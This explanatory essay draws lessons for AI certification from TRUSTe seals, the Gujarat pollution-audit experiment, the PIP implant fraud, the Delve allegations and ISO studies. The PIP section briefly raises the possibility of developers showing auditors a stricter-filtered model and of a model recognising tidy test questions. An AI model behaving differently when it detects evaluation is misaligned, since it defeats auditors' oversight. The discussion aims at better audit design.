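Adverse selection of this kind seems to have happened with website seals. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) compared sites with and without a privacy seal among roughly half a million of the web's most visited sites. The best-known seal came from TRUSTe, an American certifier. A competing seal, BBBOnLine, belonged to the Better Business Bureau, a network of business associations.

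The data on the sites' conduct came from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software tested websites automatically. The software entered a new e-mail address in each sign-up form and counted the messages that followed. It also installed the programs that sites offered and scanned them for spyware. A single sign-up at one TRUSTe-certified site that promised free gifts led to 485 e-mails a week. Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

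| Group of sites | Sites | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without it | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With the BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without it | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

A seal should raise a visitor's confidence only if

P(seal | trustworthy) > P(seal | untrustworthy),

that is, if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. For TRUSTe, the first figure was 0.17 per cent and the second 0.38 per cent. A rational visitor who saw the seal should have become more suspicious. The difference persisted when Edelman allowed for a site's popularity and type, and when he looked only at sites with sign-up forms or downloads, which have more ways to fail the tests.

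BBBOnLine checked applicants in more detail and did better, though the numbers are small. Three of its 287 sites were untrustworthy. If its sites had been no different from the rest, about seven would have been untrustworthy, and there would have been three or fewer about 7 per cent of the time by chance.

TRUSTe (2006) rejected the conclusion when an earlier version of the study appeared. It said that 12 per cent of applicants failed to earn the seal and that every certified site had had to change its policies, practices or website first. Both sides could be right, because TRUSTe required a privacy policy and a complaints procedure but did not limit how many e-mails a site sent or ban it from offering spyware. A site could rewrite its privacy policy to get the seal and keep sending people large numbers of e-mails. Edelman's comparison shows what a visitor should have concluded from the seal,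 but not whether the seal improved its holders' conduct, because sites that began much worse than average could have improved and still been worse than average.

TRUSTe's enforcement gave sites little reason to improve after certification. According to Edelman, TRUSTe received 3,416 complaints from January 2003 onwards and concluded that none required any member to change anything. He cites a count of two revocations in ten years. He also found that the membership became less trustworthy as it grew. By SiteAdvisor's later tests, none of the 28 members in January 1998 was untrustworthy, but 3.4 per cent of the 1,554 members in January 2006 were. Edelman suggests that users were slow to revise their opinion of the seal, so later applicants benefited from the good reputation of the first.

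In November 2014, the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that TRUSTe had told the public it recertified companies every year but had skipped the annual review more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013. TRUSTe settled, paid $200,000 and accepted a ban on misrepresenting its certification process. The payment was less than $200 for each skipped review, while TRUSTe's fees were as high as $7,999 a year, according to Edelman's comparison of the two seals. By the reasoning in the example above, a penalty that small makes skipping reviews profitable even if a regulator is certain to find out.

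BBBOnLine, the stricter competitor, had issued only 631 privacy certificates, had a backlog of applicants, and eventually closed the programme to new applicants. A careful certifier costs more and approves fewer clients, so firms that want a quick seal go elsewhere. AI certifiers face the same pressure, since companies can choose among them and some certifiers already advertise their speed.

The mismatch between TRUSTe's rules and people's expectations has a close parallel in AI, where a mark may cover a company's policies while users care about the answers. But many buyers of AI certificates are businesses whose staff can ask for the full report, so they should be harder to mislead than someone filling in a web form. Accredited ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers also answer to an outside body. Researchers could use Edelman's method to test whether these differences are enough, by putting the same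 questions to certified and uncertified chatbots and counting the bad answers in each group.

### Auditors who depend on the factories they inspect

A factory that chooses and pays its own auditor can choose a lenient one. Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to hire an outside auditor, who visits three times a year and measures what comes out of the chimneys and pipes. The regulator recertifies audit teams every two years, an audit firm may work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and an auditor who files false reports can be disqualified. Plants still told researchers that they could buy a report for as little as 10,000 rupees, well below the cost of taking the measurements.

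Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different arrangement. Their two-year experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. About half the plants, chosen at random, came under new rules, while the rest stayed under the old ones.

| | Old rules | New rules |
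|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | A random draw |
| Who pays | The plant, about 24,000 rupees on average | A central fund, 45,000 rupees on average |
| Repeat measurements | None that auditors knew of | An independent team repeats 20 per cent of readings, unannounced |
| Bonus for accuracy | No | In the second year |

To check the ordinary auditors' honesty, the researchers also sent the independent teams to plants under the old rules. The ordinary auditors had reported about 85 per cent of their readings as within the legal limit, but the repeat measurements put only 56 per cent there, so 29 per cent of the readings were falsely reported as compliant. For airborne particles, 73 per cent of the auditors' readings fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, where a reading is acceptable without looking suspiciously good. Only 19 per cent of the repeat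 measurements fell in that range.

The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent, from 29 per cent of readings to roughly 5 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules in the same year, and they reported higher pollution at the plants where the new rules applied, so the drop wasn't due to better auditors. The same people, with the same training and equipment, told the truth more often when a client couldn't dismiss them for it and somebody might check their work.

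Plants under the new rules then reduced their pollution. About six months after the last audit, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of plants under the old rules (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary). The reduction was clear for water pollution, at 0.30, but smaller and not statistically significant for air. A few very dirty plants under the old rules account for part of the difference. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the overall effect fell to between 0.11 and 0.14.

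The share of readings within the limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts in pollution, and many of them remained above the limit. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the regulator, which reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so an honest report posed little risk to a plant slightly over it.

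That explanation matters for AI because it means honest auditing worked through a regulator that could punish the plants. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had cut off the water or electricity of about 10 per cent of them at least once. If an AI auditor reports honestly to a developer and nobody else acts on the report, the Gujarat results give little reason to expect the developer to change. The results are more encouraging for laws such as Illinois's, under which officials receive the report and can impose fines.

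We also can't tell which parts of the reform made the difference. The researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements together because the sample was too small to test them separately. Reported pollution jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but this comparison wasn't randomised. Copying only the cheapest part of the reform would therefore be risky. For instance, repeat measurements without random assignment would still give auditors a reason to seek a reputation for leniency.

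Repeat measurements should transfer fairly easily to AI. A second evaluator could secretly repeat a fifth of the tests on the same version of the model within a few days. Some disagreement is normal, since the model's answers vary. If a chatbot fails 2 per cent of the time and two evaluators each ask 1,000 questions, their results will usually differ by no more than about 1.2 percentage points. An auditor whose results are regularly more favourable by a wider margin would need to explain why.

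Assigning auditors at random would be harder for AI than it was in Gujarat. Hundreds of Indian plants needed much the same measurements, and dozens of firms could take them. Only a handful of organisations can test a frontier model well, and developers would have reasonable worries about opening their systems to one they had never dealt with. Where the European Commission assigns the notified body under the EU AI Act, it copies one part of the Gujarat reform, but the provider still pays. Pollution also has an accepted unit and a legal limit, so everyone in Gujarat agreed on what a correct reading was, whereas two honest AI evaluators can disagree about whether an answer was harmful.

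### The implants that TÜV Rheinland certified

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants filled with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. By the time French inspectors uncovered this in 2010, hundreds of thousands of women around the world had the implants. The German notified body TÜV Rheinland had certified PIP's quality system, and the implants carried the CE mark.

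EU law at the time required TÜV Rheinland to assess PIP's quality system and examine the design documents, then visit periodically to check that PIP was still following the approved system. TÜV Rheinland made eight visits between 1998 and 2008, all announced in advance. It never examined PIP's business records or had the implants tested. The approved design was sound, but PIP was putting something else in the implants.

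Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that checking PIP's invoices and delivery notes would have revealed which silicone it was buying. In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the Court of Justice of the EU ruled that a notified body had no general duty to visit unannounced, test devices or examine business records. However, if it had evidence that a device might not comply with the rules, it had to take all the steps necessary to find out. The court left liability towards patients to national law, and national courts have differed. Germany's Federal Court of Justice dismissed Schmitt's claim later in 2017, but in 2020 it held in another implant case that a notified body can in principle owe damages. In France, the Paris Court of Appeal found in 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent.

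The obvious weakness of the rule in *Schmitt* is that a certifier who checks little will seldom find evidence that obliges it to check more. EU lawmakers responded with stricter rules for medical devices, under which a notified body must now visit manufacturers like PIP unannounced at least once every five years and test a sample of devices.

The PIP fraud shows how a company can satisfy its certifier for a decade by behaving correctly on the days when the certifier comes. One case can't show how often certified manufacturers cheat, and most of them presumably don't. AI developers could do something similar by giving auditors a version of the model with stricter filters than the one customers use. Auditors could check for this in records that the developer keeps for other purposes, the equivalent of PIP's invoices. If the maker of Sifter, the hiring software, told its auditor that it still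 used the model it had tested in January, its bills from the model supplier would show whether that was true.

Unannounced checks are also much cheaper for a chatbot than for a factory. An auditor can open an ordinary customer account, ask the questions a tenant would ask, and compare the answers with those from the official test. The company wouldn't know which customer was the auditor, although the model might recognise test questions if they looked too tidy. This works only for products on sale. To check a developer's internal models, an auditor would need access to the company's own logs.

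### The allegations against Delve

Delve, an American start-up founded in 2023, sells AI software that helps companies obtain security and privacy certificates and reports. One of these is SOC 2, a data protection review now offered jointly with AIUC-1. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reports that Delve promised to cut the process from weeks or months to days, and that in January 2026 it claimed more than 1,000 customers in over 50 countries. Independent accountants are supposed to review each customer's controls and write the SOC 2 report.

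A former client, writing under the pseudonym DeepDelver, accused Delve of supplying compliance without real audits. In *Delve*, DeepDelver alleges that the company acted as the auditor itself by drafting assessments and tests in advance, and describes the product as a set of templates that customers only had to sign. The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) also reports an allegation that some of the "US-based auditors" were fronts for dubious foreign certifiers. Delve's founders denied the accusations and called the articles part of a smear campaign based on fabricated claims and data taken out of context.

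Y Combinator, the start-up investor that had backed Delve, removed the company from its directory, and the two parted ways in April 2026. According to Infinity Compliance, Delve announced a new network of auditors and offered all its customers free repeat audits. Observatorio Global UDLAP, summarising a TechCrunch report, adds that Delve said it was removing substandard audit firms from its network and that its templates were only starting points. Delve's chief executive admitted that the company "grew too fast and fell short" of its own standards. None of this proves that Delve faked audits, since an investor may leave to protect its reputation and a company may offer free audits to keep its customers. But by saying it was removing substandard firms, Delve conceded that some of the auditors in its network weren't good enough.

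The AICPA, the accountants' professional body, was worried about the same kind of problem across the industry. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026), which does not mention Delve, describes new advice for accountants who review other firms' work. Checking one SOC 2 file is often not enough, because a copied report can look good on its own. If a firm's timetables seem unreasonably short, the reviewer may compare about five files from different partners. When the risk assessments, sample sizes and test procedures are identical, the audits weren't designed around each client's risks and don't meet professional standards.

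Accreditation bodies could use this method on AI certificates now. If a certifier had given Lodger's company and a maker of warehouse robots the same list of risks, the accreditation body would know that at least one of them hadn't had a proper audit. A buyer who has only one report can't make that comparison.

### ISO 14001 and ISO 9001

The older standards most like ISO/IEC 42001 are ISO 14001, for environmental management, and ISO 9001, for quality management. Neither sets a limit on emissions or defects. Hundreds of thousands of organisations hold these certificates, so researchers have had many cases to study.

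The main difficulty is that companies choose whether to be certified. If certified factories pollute less, the certificate may have improved them, or cleaner factories may have been more likely to apply. These explanations are hard to separate without a random draw like Gujarat's, so the studies rely on statistical corrections or match each certified company with a similar uncertified one.

Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, examined more than 3,000 American facilities subject to the Clean Air Act. After correcting for the kinds of facility that choose certification, they found that those with ISO 14001 complied better with government regulations. This is encouraging because the standard's routines seem to have affected something that a regulator measured independently. But the correction can account only for differences the researchers could model, and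 an unusually conscientious manager might both seek the certificate and obey the law.

Levine and Toffel (2010), in *Quality Management and Job Quality*, compared matched companies from a sample of nearly 1,000 in California. Those that adopted ISO 9001 were considerably more likely to survive, and the survivors had faster growth in sales, jobs and wages, so certification was associated with benefits for workers as well as owners. Injury rates also fell slightly, even though ISO 9001 isn't a workplace safety standard, but the total cost of injuries didn't fall.

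*The Effect of Certification with the ISO 9000 Quality Management Standard* (Terlaak and King, 2006) followed American factories over eleven years and found that they grew faster after certification, but that improvements in their operations did not explain the growth. The effect was larger where buyers found it harder to learn about their suppliers. Customers apparently used the certificate as a signal of quality, so it benefited the holder whether or not the factory had changed anything.

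Boiral (2007), in *Corporate Greening Through ISO 14001*, found a good deal of ceremonial compliance in nine certified Canadian organisations, where staff produced documents for the auditors that had little to do with their daily work. Nine organisations are too few to establish how common this is. But Aravind and Christmann (2011), in *Decoupling of Standard Implementation from Certification*, found that the environmental performance of certified facilities depended on how well they had put the standard into practice, even though they all held the same certificate.

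These studies make it plausible that ISO/IEC 42001 will improve the conduct of some developers, most likely those that use its procedures between audits. However, the same management routine could produce much less improvement at an AI developer than at a factory if the developer's managers can see less of the harm. A factory manager with a new environmental system has a meter on the chimney and knows the legal limit, so the monthly review can compare emissions with the limit. If Lodger's company counts only the complaints it receives, its review will miss every tenant who followed bad advice without realizing it was bad.

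Researchers could apply the Californian design to AI. They would match companies that obtain ISO/IEC 42001 certificates with similar companies that don't, and send both groups' chatbots the same secret test questions before certification and a year afterwards. If the failure rate fell from 3 to 1 per cent for the certified companies' chatbots and from 3 to 2 per cent for the others, certification could account for at most one percentage point of the improvement, because the uncertified group improved by the other point without it. The first round of questions has to be sent before certification, so this design can't be used for Anthropic and OpenAI, which are already certified.
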